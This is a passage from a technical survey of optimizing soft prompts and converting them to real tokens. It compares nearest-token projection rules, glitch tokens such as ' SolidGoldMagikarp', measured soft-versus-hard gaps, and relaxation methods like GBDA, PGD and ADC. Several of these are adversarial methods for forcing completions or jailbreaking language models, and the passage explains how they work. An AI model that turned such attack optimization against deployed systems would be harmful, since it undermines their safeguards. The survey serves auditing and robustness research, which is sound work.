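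A more hopeful finding comes from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), an early study of soft prompts. The five nearest neighbors of a trained vector formed tight groups of related words, while those of random vectors did not. For a question-answering task in which about 20% of the questions were on nature and science, words like "science" and "technology" often appeared among the neighbors, so the neighbors can carry some information about the task. But the nearest words made little sense when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same neighbors.

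### Tokens that attract projections

Some tokens are the nearest neighbor of many vectors, regardless of how those vectors affect the model's output. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found this while building a tool that generated prompts by optimizing input embeddings until a GPT model gave a target completion a high probability. Most of the embedding space corresponds to no token, so they added terms that kept the optimized embeddings close to those of real tokens.

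To check whether related tokens lie near each other, they also sorted the vocabulary into clusters and found the token nearest each cluster's center. The same few odd tokens kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". These centers were averages of the embeddings in each cluster, not optimized prompts. Many of the odd tokens were close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 token embeddings.

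Odd tokens attract optimized vectors because they lie near the centroid. In GPT-J, an average token is 1.003 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from it. A vector that is 1.0 from the centroid, in a direction unrelated to any token, is about 1.002 from " SolidGoldMagikarp" and about 1.42 from an average token. An average token is nearer only if its direction from the centroid is within about 60 degrees of the vector's. The optimized vectors above often have no such neighbor, so projection can easily replace them with an odd token. A vector much farther from the centroid is less likely to have this problem, because its direction matters more.

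The nearest token may also be one the model can't use properly. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*) gave models three examples of repeating a string and then asked for a fourth. GPT-J repeated all 100 ordinary words but only 17 of 85 odd tokens. They guess that the tokenizer's vocabulary came from web text full of usernames and log files, much of which was left out of the training data, so the model hardly ever saw these tokens.

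In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the odd tokens are instead among the farthest from the centroid, and the closest are common ones such as " It" and " That". Vectors with no clear neighbor would therefore tend to project onto common words. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so training pushes the embeddings of tokens that never occur. GPT-J, however, reportedly uses separate matrices, and its odd tokens cluster around the centroid.

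A five-token prompt that Shi and colleagues found for news topics with AutoPrompt-SGD begins with "EStreamFrame", one of the 141 tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. Five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would include one from that list about 1.4% of the time. But this is a single case, and the token might have been in the prompt from the start of the run. The prompt still reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 49.7% for no prompt.

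### Straight-line distance, cosine similarity and dot product

FluentPrompt and the PEZ code can pick different tokens because they measure nearness differently, and a third common rule is the dot product. For a vector $v$ and a token embedding $e$, the squared straight-line (Euclidean) distance is

$$\lVert v-e\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot e.$$

The first term is the same for every token, so only the other two affect the choice.

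| Rule | Picks the token with the highest | Effect of the token's length | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | $v\cdot e - \tfrac12\lVert e\rVert^2$ | Counts against long tokens | Shi and colleagues |
| Cosine similarity | $v\cdot e \,/\, \lVert e\rVert$ | None | The PEZ code |
| Dot product | $v\cdot e$ | Usually favors long tokens | *Prompt Waywardness* |

The three rules would always agree if all token embeddings had the same length, but they don't. With three tokens at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the dot product picks 3 for any positive $v$ and 1 for any negative $v$, and never picks 2. Cosine similarity gives all three the same score. Only straight-line distance gives every token its own region. The proof in *Prompt Waywardness* covers only true distance measures, so it doesn't apply to the dot product used in the experiments, although the high overlaps show that most tokens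 in the chosen texts did have a region.

One argument for cosine similarity is that most language models rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer's computation, so an embedding's direction probably matters more than its length. Length still has some effect, because a longer vector changes proportionally less when each layer adds its output to it.

Cosine similarity doesn't get rid of the attracting tokens either. When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the closest tokens by cosine distance, the odd tokens appeared for almost any token they tried. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector (the centroid) and an individual vector of the same length, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. Two ordinary tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A token at the centroid has a similarity of 0.71 to every ordinary token, so it is the nearest neighbor of all of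 them.

None of the rules uses the loss. Suppose the soft optimum from the curvature example is at $(1, 1)$, the steep token at $(1.3, 1)$ and the flat token at $(1, 2)$. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity both pick the steep token, which raises the loss by 4.5. The dot product picks the flat token, which raises it by 0.5, but only because that token's vector is longer. If the flat token were at $(1, 0)$ instead, it would be the same distance from the optimum and still raise the loss by only 0.5, but all three rules would pick the steep token.

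## How large is the gap when it is measured?

Researchers compare soft and hard prompts in three ways, and the size of the gap differs so much among them that a figure from one comparison can't be used for another.

### Three measurements

The discretization gap, covered in the previous section, is $L(\mathrm{Proj}(s)) - L(s)$ for a soft prompt $s$.

The best-prompt gap compares the best soft prompt with the best hard prompt $h$ that any method can find. The hard prompt can come from PEZ, coordinate search or a person, and it need not resemble $s$.

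A transfer comparison runs both prompts on a different model and compares their scores. Either prompt can lose some of its effect on the new model for reasons unrelated to projection.

The discretization gap and the best-prompt gap are related, because a projected prompt is itself a hard prompt:

$$L(\mathrm{Proj}(s)) - L(s) = \big[L(h) - L(s)\big] + \big[L(\mathrm{Proj}(s)) - L(h)\big].$$

The first bracket is the best-prompt gap, the loss added by restricting the prompt to real tokens. The second is the further loss from choosing those tokens by projection. Suppose the total loss is 0.1 for the soft prompt, 2.1 for the best hard prompt and 9.1 for the projected prompt. The discretization gap is then 9.0, of which 2.0 comes from the restriction to real tokens and 7.0 from projection. The target completion has a probability of 0.90 after the soft prompt, 0.12 after the best hard prompt and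 about 0.0001 after the projected prompt.

### The best soft prompt against the best hard prompt

Most published figures are best-prompt gaps, and most are measured in accuracy rather than loss. Wen and colleagues report them for three text classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, using ten-token hard prompts. The table gives validation accuracy, averaged over five runs for the optimized prompts. The "no prompt" column gives the model's accuracy with only a fixed template around the text.

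| Task | No prompt | PEZ | Best hard prompt from any method tested | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews, two classes) | 80.84% | 88.12% | 88.33% (FluentPrompt) | 93.35% |
| AGNEWS (news topics, four classes) | 58.34% | 77.06% | 77.06% (PEZ) | 92.76% |
| Amazon (product reviews, two classes) | not given | 87.70% | 87.78% (PEZ with the fluency term) | 94.65% |

On AGNEWS, the PEZ prompt makes more than three times as many errors as the soft prompt. It achieves 54% of the soft prompt's improvement over the bare template on AGNEWS and 58% on SST-2.

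The choice of hard-prompt method made much less difference. AutoPrompt-SGD, FluentPrompt and the two versions of PEZ were within 2.7 points of each other on AGNEWS and within 0.8 on the other two tasks. Ten real tokens may not be able to do much better on these tasks. But all of these methods combine gradient steps with projection, so they may share a weakness, and a different kind of search might find better prompts.

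The gap was smaller with very little training data. Wen and colleagues trained three-token prompts for AGNEWS on two or four examples per class and averaged the results over 100 runs. With two examples, the soft prompt reached 74.92% and PEZ 70.93%, a gap of 4.0 points. With four, they reached 79.93% and 74.15%, a gap of 5.8 points. The gap was 15.7 points in the full-data experiment, although that experiment also used longer prompts in a different position.

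In image classification, more data again widened the gap between the soft prompt and the best hard prompts, although it narrowed the gap for PEZ. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026) adapted a version of CLIP to eleven image datasets with 1 to 16 labeled images per class. They compared CoOp, which trains soft vectors placed next to the class name, with three hard-prompt methods: PEZ; ProAPO, an evolutionary search over prompts in ordinary language; and their own method, TPB, which combines the votes of up to 50 classifiers built from readable prompts.

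| Method | Type of prompt | Accuracy, 1 image per class | Accuracy, 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | Handwritten | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| CoOp | Soft | 59.3% | 73.0% |
| PEZ | Hard | 42.4% | 61.1% |
| ProAPO | Hard, readable | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| TPB | Many hard prompts, readable | 63.8% | 70.3% |

With 16 images per class, the gap between soft and hard prompts is 11.9 points when PEZ produces the hard prompts and 8.6 points when ProAPO does. TPB narrows it to 2.7 points, but it uses a committee of prompts, so comparing it with a single soft prompt is not fair. Jin and colleagues had to adapt PEZ to this task, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

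With one image per class, both readable methods beat the soft prompt, while PEZ scored 16.9 points below the soft prompt. On the training data, no hard prompt can have a lower loss than the best possible soft prompt, because a soft prompt can hold any token's embedding. But these scores are for new images, and a soft prompt can overfit when each class has only one training image.

In object detection, the gap was smaller again. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to 20 specialized datasets with ten annotated images each. Soft prompts of one to three vectors reached a mean average precision of 14.2 out of 100, compared with 12.5 for the best automatic search over text and 11.3 for handwritten instructions. Most of these figures come from single runs, and repeated runs varied by 20–28%, so the 1.7-point gap between soft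 prompts and text search is fairly uncertain.

The gap can look very large when a soft prompt is compared with text that nobody optimized. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, a 256-vector soft prompt made a model imitate a better-trained version of itself on math problems. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, while written instructions telling the model to check its work closed at most 2.1%. Those instructions were poor substitutes for the soft prompt, but a search over real tokens might have done much better.

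Nearly all of these experiments score a prompt on new examples. A prompt that forces a completion only has to work for one text, so overfitting does no harm and the extra freedom of a soft prompt can only help. The best-prompt gap for forced completions could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

### Soft, projected and searched suffixes on one target

A study can separate the two parts of the discretization gap only if it runs a soft prompt, its projection and a search over real tokens on the same target. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, does this, though its target is not a completion. Its search over real tokens is a variant of GCG. The thesis describes PEZ as a related method but reports no PEZ results.

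The target is a state inside the model. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Akar built one for answering in German by averaging the difference between the model's activations on German texts and on their English counterparts. He then searched for a suffix, a prompt placed after the user's text, that would produce the same activations without the vector. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

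$$L(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\lVert a_{\ell,p}(s)-t_{\ell,p}\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_{\ell,p}(s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ when the prompt ends in suffix $s$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the activation with the steering vector added. The sum covers four layers and the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer. A strength setting multiplies the vector, so a strength of 2.0 adds twice as much as 1.0.

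For each of 30 English prompts, Akar optimized a soft suffix of 20 vectors for 150 steps and, separately, a discrete suffix of 20 tokens for 250 steps. The discrete search tried 512 candidate suffixes per step, each with a single token changed. An answer counted as a success if it did not just repeat itself and a language-detection program classified it as German.

| Model | Strength | Soft suffix | Discrete suffix |
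|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.67% (29 of 30) | 53.33% (16 of 30) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.33% (28 of 30) | 86.67% (26 of 30) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.33% (28 of 30) | 80.00% (24 of 30) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.00% (21 of 30) | 96.67% (29 of 30) |

The largest gap, 43 points on Gemma at strength 1.0, is not very stable. When Akar repeated that discrete search with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the success rate rose from 53.33% to 70.00%, a change he considers within the usual variation between random seeds. At strength 2.0, the two suffixes' success counts differ by two prompts. Adding the steering vector directly, without a suffix, produced German answers to 27 of the 30 prompts at that strength, so both suffixes worked about as well as the steering they were meant to reproduce.

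On Qwen at strength 2.0, the soft suffix did much worse than the discrete one because the model often returned an empty answer. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to extreme values that the model couldn't decode. The discrete suffix probably avoided this because it couldn't match the target as closely. Akar also reports that soft suffixes reached lower losses than any discrete suffix, so in this case a closer match to the target apparently produced worse behavior. The loss for a forced completion is a safer target, since a total below $\ln 2$ guarantees an exact match.

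Akar then projected the soft suffixes using cosine similarity, and the projected suffixes produced no German answers. He does not state which model or strength this test used, but the soft suffixes had succeeded on at least 70% of prompts in every setting, so the drop was probably 70 percentage points or more.

If projection fails in the same way at every setting, comparing it with the discrete search shows where the loss comes from. On Gemma at strength 1.0, the soft suffix worked on 29 prompts, the discrete search on 16 and the projection on none. The restriction to real tokens accounts for 13 of the 29 lost successes, and choosing the tokens by projection accounts for 16. At strength 2.0, the restriction accounts for 2 and projection for 26. Suffixes of real tokens that produced German answers existed, but projection didn't find them. The restriction's true share may be smaller, because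 a longer discrete search might have found better suffixes.

The result is weaker evidence about forced completions. Akar also ran ordinary GCG on a fixed target text, a German sentence announcing an answer in German, but he scored the answers by language and did not check whether the model reproduced the sentence. He ran no soft suffix on that target.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a much milder effect of projection. Replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement in detection. The prompts had at most three vectors, so few errors could accumulate. The result is still odd for text tokens, because the nearest one was usually the space character that training had started from, and the method uses a space because it doesn't change the prompt's meaning. Image patches may account for much of the improvement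 that remained, and they can't be typed into a text prompt.

### Prompts moved to another model

Soft prompts lose their advantage in Wen and colleagues' image experiments. Each prompt has eight tokens or eight vectors, and its score is the similarity between the original picture and one generated from the prompt.

| Image collection | Soft prompt | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| LAION (varied web images) | 0.408 | 0.697 |
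| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.420 | 0.674 |
| Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) | 0.451 | 0.602 |
| Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings) | 0.554 | 0.711 |

This comparison measures transfer, since the prompts were optimized against CLIP, but Stable Diffusion generated the images and a larger CLIP model scored them. The table doesn't show how well each prompt did on the model it was optimized for, where the soft prompt may well have been ahead. A plausible reason the soft prompt fell behind here is that Stable Diffusion was trained on encodings of real text, and the soft prompt's encoding resembles none of them.

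Hard prompts can also fit the source model too closely. Longer prompts always lowered the loss on the CLIP model, but the generated pictures stopped improving at about 16 tokens.

For language models, there is often no soft-prompt score to compare with the hard-prompt score. Wen and colleagues took the PEZ prompts they had found for SST-2 on GPT-2 Large and tested them on four larger models, but they list the soft prompt as impossible to transfer. With the fluency term, the hard prompts raised accuracy above the bare template on all four models, by 4.7 points on the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model and by 13.7 points on the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The hard prompts still lost some of their effect in transfer. On AGNEWS, the prompts from plain PEZ fell from 77.06% on GPT-2 Large to 59.45% on GPT-2 XL, with a standard deviation of 8.63 points, and the XL model reached 52.42% with no prompt.

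Jin and colleagues found that PEZ prompts can do worse than a handwritten template on a new model. Prompts optimized on a small CLIP model raised its accuracy from 55.98% to 61.09%. On a larger CLIP model, the same prompts reached 53.02%, while a handwritten template reached 71.07%. The optimized prompt for the pug class was a string of unrelated words, fragments and symbols followed by the word "pug". Jin and colleagues conclude that text transfers well when it stays close to ordinary language, and that gibberish can act as a code that works only for one model. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the fluency term raised the transferred AGNEWS accuracy from 59.45% to 67.59%.

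Soft prompts sometimes transfer between models better than text does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes loading soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They scored 11.6 on average, compared with 9.3 for written instructions derived from them, and did better than those instructions on 18 of 20 datasets. The model itself wrote the instructions as summaries, so this isn't a test of projected or searched tokens. Compared with no added prompt, the soft prompts raised the newer model's scores on 13 datasets and lowered them on 7.

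These comparisons matter when an auditor has the weights of one model and can only send text to another. An auditor who wants to force a completion from one particular model can mostly ignore them.

### Two losses from one run

For forced completions, the most direct evidence would be a plot of the soft prompt's target loss and its projection's target loss at each step of the same run. A literature search found no paper with such a plot.

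Some studies come close to measuring the gap throughout an optimization. Akar plots the loss every 25 steps for discrete suffixes shared by many prompts, and it changes little after about 100 steps, but he gives no matching curve for soft suffixes. The paper on deadlocking reasoning models compares losses before and after projection, but not over the course of an optimization. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) presents a method that keeps a set of weights over the vocabulary at every position and limits the error this introduces. That error is closely related to the discretization gap, so the continuous and discrete losses could both be recorded while the optimizer runs.

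Wen and colleagues don't measure the discretization gap in their classification experiments either, and rely on *Prompt Waywardness* for the claim that it is large.

Task scores can't replace the missing losses. In the detection study, one starting point gave the lowest validation loss on every dataset but had the best or tied-best detection score on only two. An accuracy gap of 15.7 points on AGNEWS therefore doesn't imply any particular gap in target loss or show how often a ten-token completion would be exactly right.

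A researcher could record both losses by projecting a copy of the soft prompt every ten steps, running the model once on the resulting tokens and checking for an exact match. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, this would add around 3% to the computation. Plotting the losses would show whether the projected loss falls along with the soft loss, or reaches its lowest point early and then rises as the vectors move away from real tokens. If it rises, stopping early would give a better hard prompt than running to convergence.

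## How can an optimizer keep its continuous solution close to real tokens?

Most methods that try to keep optimized vectors near real tokens have the optimizer adjust a list of weights over the vocabulary for each prompt position instead of a vector. Others keep the free vectors and either add a penalty or choose the tokens more carefully at the end.

### Weights over the vocabulary

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each prompt position $i$ has $V$ weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{iV}$. None is negative and they add up to 1, like probabilities. The model receives the weighted mean of the token embeddings $e_j$:

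$$v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{V} w_{ij}\, e_j.$$

When one token has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0 (a one-hot vector), the mean is exactly that token's embedding. The allowed weight vectors form the probability simplex, which for three tokens is a triangle with a real token at each corner. As with free vectors, the best weighted prompt never has a higher loss than the best hard prompt.

A 15-token prompt for Llama 2 now has 480,000 adjustable weights instead of 61,440 vector entries, but the gradients still take little compute. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at $v_i$, the slope for the weight on token $j$ is $g_i \cdot e_j$, so one backward pass gives the slope for every token at every position, including tokens whose weight is currently zero.

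The simplex limits how far vectors can drift, but it doesn't keep them near tokens. If ten tokens each lie at distance 1 from the centroid, in orthogonal directions, and each has a weight of 0.1, their mean is about 0.95 away from each token.

A mixture of tokens can also have a lower loss than any single token. In the earlier example, with token A at 0 and token B at 1, the loss $0.3\,(x-0.5)^2$ has the gradients used there. This loss is 0.075 at either token but zero at 0.5, where equal weights on the two tokens put the vector. An optimizer that adjusts the weights will therefore settle on the even mixture.

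*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), which optimizes tokens that encode images, traces this error to the model processing an average embedding instead of averaging over the contexts that the weights describe. The two agree only when the weights are one-hot.

If an optimizer could minimize the average loss over prompts drawn from its token weights, it could convert its solution to real tokens without raising the loss. That average is linear in the weights of any single position, so moving all of a position's weight onto its best token never raises it. Doing this one position at a time produces a prompt of real tokens whose loss is no higher than the average. But computing the average exactly requires running the model on every prompt with nonzero probability, which is the search that using weights was meant to avoid.

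Most methods turn weights into tokens by taking the token with the largest weight at each position, which is called arg max. Arg max and projection can pick different tokens. For example, if tokens at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, their weighted mean is 0.98. Projection picks the token at 1 because it is nearest the mean, even though it has the least weight, while arg max picks the token at 0. Arg max should therefore be less likely to pick the odd tokens near GPT-J's centroid that projection tends to pick.

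### GBDA: noisy samples and a temperature

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, start from the average loss over sampled prompts and then approximate it. Their method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), searches for small changes to a text that make a classifier mislabel it. Each position $i$ has a row of unrestricted scores $\Theta_{i1}, \dots, \Theta_{iV}$, and a softmax turns these scores into the probabilities of drawing each token. Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing event with no gradient, so during the optimization GBDA replaces each draw with a smooth version:

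$$\tilde w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{ik}+g_{ik})/T\big)}.$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. Researchers use Gumbel noise because it makes the token with the highest noisy score an exact sample from the softmax distribution.

1. Set all scores to zero, except for a score of 12 or 15 on the token that the original text has at each position.
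2. Draw ten sets of noise and compute the weights $\tilde w$ for each.
3. Feed the weighted mean embeddings to the model and average the loss over the ten samples.
4. Update the scores with Adam at a learning rate of 0.3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 iterations.
6. Draw real tokens from the final probabilities and test them, up to 100 times.

The temperature controls how close each sample is to a single token. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and $-0.3$. The noisy scores are 2.1, 2.5 and $-0.3$. At $T=1$ the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04, while at $T=0.1$ they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0. The second token gets the largest weight in this draw, although the first has a probability of 0.67 and the second only 0.24.

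A low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot, but different samples can still give different tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* points out that nothing in the Gumbel-softmax pushes the underlying probabilities toward one choice. In the A and B example, GBDA could keep drawing each token half the time indefinitely.

GBDA chooses discrete tokens only after the optimization ends. Guo and colleagues warn that a sampled text can fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they draw up to 100 samples. With this limit, the attack reduced a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. If only one draw in twenty worked, 100 draws would still produce a success 99.4% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how good a typical draw is. The task is also easier than forcing a completion, because any wrong label counts as a success.

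Temperature has less effect in methods that use a softmax without noise. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* shows that dividing the scores by a fixed temperature $\tau$ is equivalent to multiplying the gradient-descent step by $1/\tau^2$. The lowest reachable loss doesn't change, so a low fixed temperature doesn't force the weights to concentrate. Its method therefore lowers the temperature during the run and takes the arg max at the end. On a small linear test problem, the relevant part of the loss still ended up to 1.31 decibels (about 35%) above the exact optimum.

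The softmax has another drawback. By the chain rule, the slope for a score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_k} = \frac{w_k}{T}\Big(s_k - \sum_j w_j s_j\Big),$$

where $s_k$ is the slope for the weight itself. A token with a weight of one in a million therefore has almost no gradient, however useful it would be. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested an older softmax method that recovers a prompt from a model's internal activations. On Llama-7B it recovered 0.4% of the tokens from layer 4 and none from layers 8 and 16, and they trace much of this failure to vanishing gradients.

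Despite that result, softmax weights can still work. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses them to recover exact inputs from known outputs. It starts with equal weights on all tokens and updates the scores with a variant of Adam, which probably helps by scaling up small gradients.

### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* drops the softmax and optimizes the weights directly. A gradient step can make weights negative or change their sum, so projected gradient descent (PGD) moves them back to the closest point on the simplex after each step.

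1. Compute the gradient $G$ of the target loss with respect to the weights $W$.
2. Take a step, $W \leftarrow W - \alpha G$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
3. Project each position's weights onto the simplex.
4. If the weights are too spread out, push them toward fewer tokens (the entropy projection).
5. Take the arg max at each position, run the model on these tokens and record their loss.
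6. Save the tokens if their loss is the lowest so far, and return to step 1.

The simplex projection subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every weight and sets negative results to zero. To find $\psi$, the algorithm sorts the stepped weights from largest to smallest, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$, and counts how many will stay positive. That count, $\rho$, is the number of positions $i$ in the sorted list for which

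$$\mu_i - \frac{1}{i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mu_j - 1\Big) > 0, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \psi = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{\rho}\mu_j - 1\Big).$$

A three-token vocabulary might have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a gradient of $(-0.8, 0.2, 1.0)$ and a learning rate of 0.5, a gradient step changes the weights to $(0.9, 0.2, -0.3)$, which sum to 0.8 and include a negative value.

| Sorted weight | Running sum | Test value | Stays positive? |
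|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − (0.9 − 1)/1 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 − (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.15 | Yes |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 − (0.8 − 1)/3 = −0.23 | No |

Two weights stay positive, so $\psi = (1.1 - 1)/2 = 0.05$ and the new weights are $(0.85, 0.15, 0)$. The third token's weight can become positive again because the next gradient still includes a slope for it. The paper's printed pseudocode leaves out the brackets around the sum minus 1. Without them, the weights in this example add up to 2.15 instead of 1.

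The projection tends to produce zeros by itself, but nothing guarantees that only one weight remains. The entropy projection adds a limit on the spread, which the paper measures with the Gini index, $S = 1 - \sum_j w_j^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and approaches 1 for an even mixture of many. For a fixed number $k$ of nonzero weights, all weight vectors with the same $S$ lie at the same distance from the even mixture, and that distance is

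$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - 1/k}.$$

If the current weights are closer than $R$ to the even mixture, the algorithm moves them directly away from it until they are at distance $R$, then applies the simplex projection again in case a weight has become negative.

In the example, $(0.85, 0.15)$ has a Gini index of 0.255. If the limit is 0.1, $R$ is 0.632, but the weights are only 0.495 from $(0.5, 0.5)$. Moving them outward to that distance gives $(0.947, 0.053)$, whose index is 0.1. This step shifts weight toward the tokens that already have the most, as rounding does, without using the loss. It goes only part of the way, though, and the next gradient step can reverse it.

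For A and B, the same limit of 0.1 would put the vector about 0.053 from one of the tokens, where the loss is 0.06. The token's own loss is 0.075, so the gap falls from 0.075 to 0.015. But the gap shrinks only because the relaxed loss rises, and the hard prompt is no better than before. In a larger problem, the constraint can help by steering the search toward mixtures whose loss stays low after rounding.

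PGD can also change the length of the prompt by giving each position a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and adding $\log(m_i m_j)$ to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. A token with $m_i = 0$ gets no attention from other positions, and one with $m_i = 0.5$ gets half the usual attention before renormalizing. Real text has no half-present tokens, so this is a second relaxation with its own error.

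The paper uses Adam and gradually tightens the entropy limit, then varies the limit and the learning rate in cycles. After a set number of steps without improvement, the optimizer restarts from the best tokens so far. The projections take little time. On Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, PGD ran 28.2 iterations per second, compared with 29.3 for GBDA.

The evidence for the entropy projection is weak. In the paper's ablation on Vicuna, the mean cross-entropy was $0.092 \pm 0.014$ with neither the entropy projection nor the flexible length, $0.085 \pm 0.010$ with only the flexible length, and $0.078 \pm 0.009$ with both. These differences are within the standard errors. The paper attributes most of the improvement over GBDA to the direct weights.

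In an example on the Falcon model, PGD narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. Ten candidates at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ prompts, and an even mixture of ten tokens can be far from each of the ten. The paper reports that many iterations can pass before the arg max tokens improve. PGD computes the loss of the discrete tokens at every step, so it returns a prompt with a known loss.

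### ADC: fewer tokens as the target gets closer

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, limit the number of tokens with nonzero weight and tie that limit to progress. They found that the loss rises sharply if an optimizer finishes with dense weights (many nonzero entries) and only then takes the arg max. Their method, ADC, allows dense weights while the model is still getting the target wrong, and removes them as it gets the target right. The number of tokens allowed per position is

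$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model mispredicts}).$$

When three target tokens are wrong, each position may mix about 20 vocabulary tokens. When one is wrong, each may mix 2.7 on average, and when none are wrong, each must be one-hot. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there is no limit once eleven target tokens are wrong.

When $S$ isn't a whole number, ADC assigns different limits to different positions. For $S = 2.72$ and a 20-token prompt, 14 random positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. To enforce a limit, ADC keeps the largest entries at a position, replaces any negative ones with zero, adds a tiny constant and rescales the result to sum to 1. With a limit of two tokens, the stepped weights $(0.9, 0.2, -0.3)$ become $(0.818, 0.182, 0)$. The method is simple and Hu and colleagues report that it works well, although it doesn't find the nearest point on the simplex.

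The ADC paper gives two versions of its limit on the number of tokens per position. The formula is based on the number of wrong tokens, while a later passage uses the exponential of the loss. For example, if the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.6, it mispredicts none of them, so the first version makes every position one-hot immediately. The total loss is 5.11, so the second would still allow about 165 tokens per position. Anyone who reimplements ADC has to choose between them.

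The optimizer is gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 and a momentum of 0.99, so each update reflects roughly the last hundred gradients. The momentum matters because cutting the weights back to a few tokens at every step undoes most of that step's change. Once all positions are one-hot, the model runs on real tokens, and the momentum works much like PEZ's stored vector. A position then switches from token $a$ to token $b$ only when the accumulated gradient for $a$ exceeds that for $b$ by more than 0.1, the reciprocal of the learning rate.

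Hu and colleagues avoid the softmax because its gradients vanish. They optimize the token weights directly, so a token that ADC has cut to zero can regain weight as easily as any other. The starting weights come from a softmax of random numbers, so every position starts close to the average of the vocabulary. ADC runs up to 5,000 steps from 16 such starts at once.

After every step, ADC takes the arg max and tests the resulting hard prompt, stopping if it works. The gap between the continuous and hard prompts is zero when every position is one-hot, but positions may not stay one-hot. When a mixture of two or three tokens predicts the entire target correctly, the next step makes it one-hot. If the one-hot prompt then gets some target tokens wrong, the limit loosens and allows mixtures again. ADC also progresses slowly once the loss is low, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its large, fixed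 learning rate. A variant, ADC+, passes the best tokens to GCG for the final 100 steps.

### Exponentiated gradient descent

A gradient step can also multiply the weights instead of adding to them, which makes negative weights impossible. Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth introduced this update, exponentiated gradient descent (EGD), in 1997:

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j \exp(-\eta\, s_j)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(-\eta\, s_k)},$$

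where $s_j$ is the slope for weight $j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. Dividing by the sum is the only projection it needs.

Language researchers used it before anyone applied it to prompts. *Towards Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) used it to search for translations. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) added a step that converts the weights to one-hot vectors before they enter the model, while the gradient still updates the continuous weights. As in PEZ, the loss is then always computed on real tokens, and the error is in the gradient instead.

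*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) applies the update to 20-token prompts but feeds the model the weighted mean. The algorithm starts from random weights and uses a learning rate of 0.1. After every step, it takes the arg max and runs the model on the resulting tokens. It returns the hard prompt with the lowest loss.

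The update rules use the same gradient differently. The table shows each one applied to the three-token example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no momentum or Adam.

| Update | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| PGD: simplex projection, no entropy limit | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0 |
| ADC: keep the two largest and rescale | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0 |
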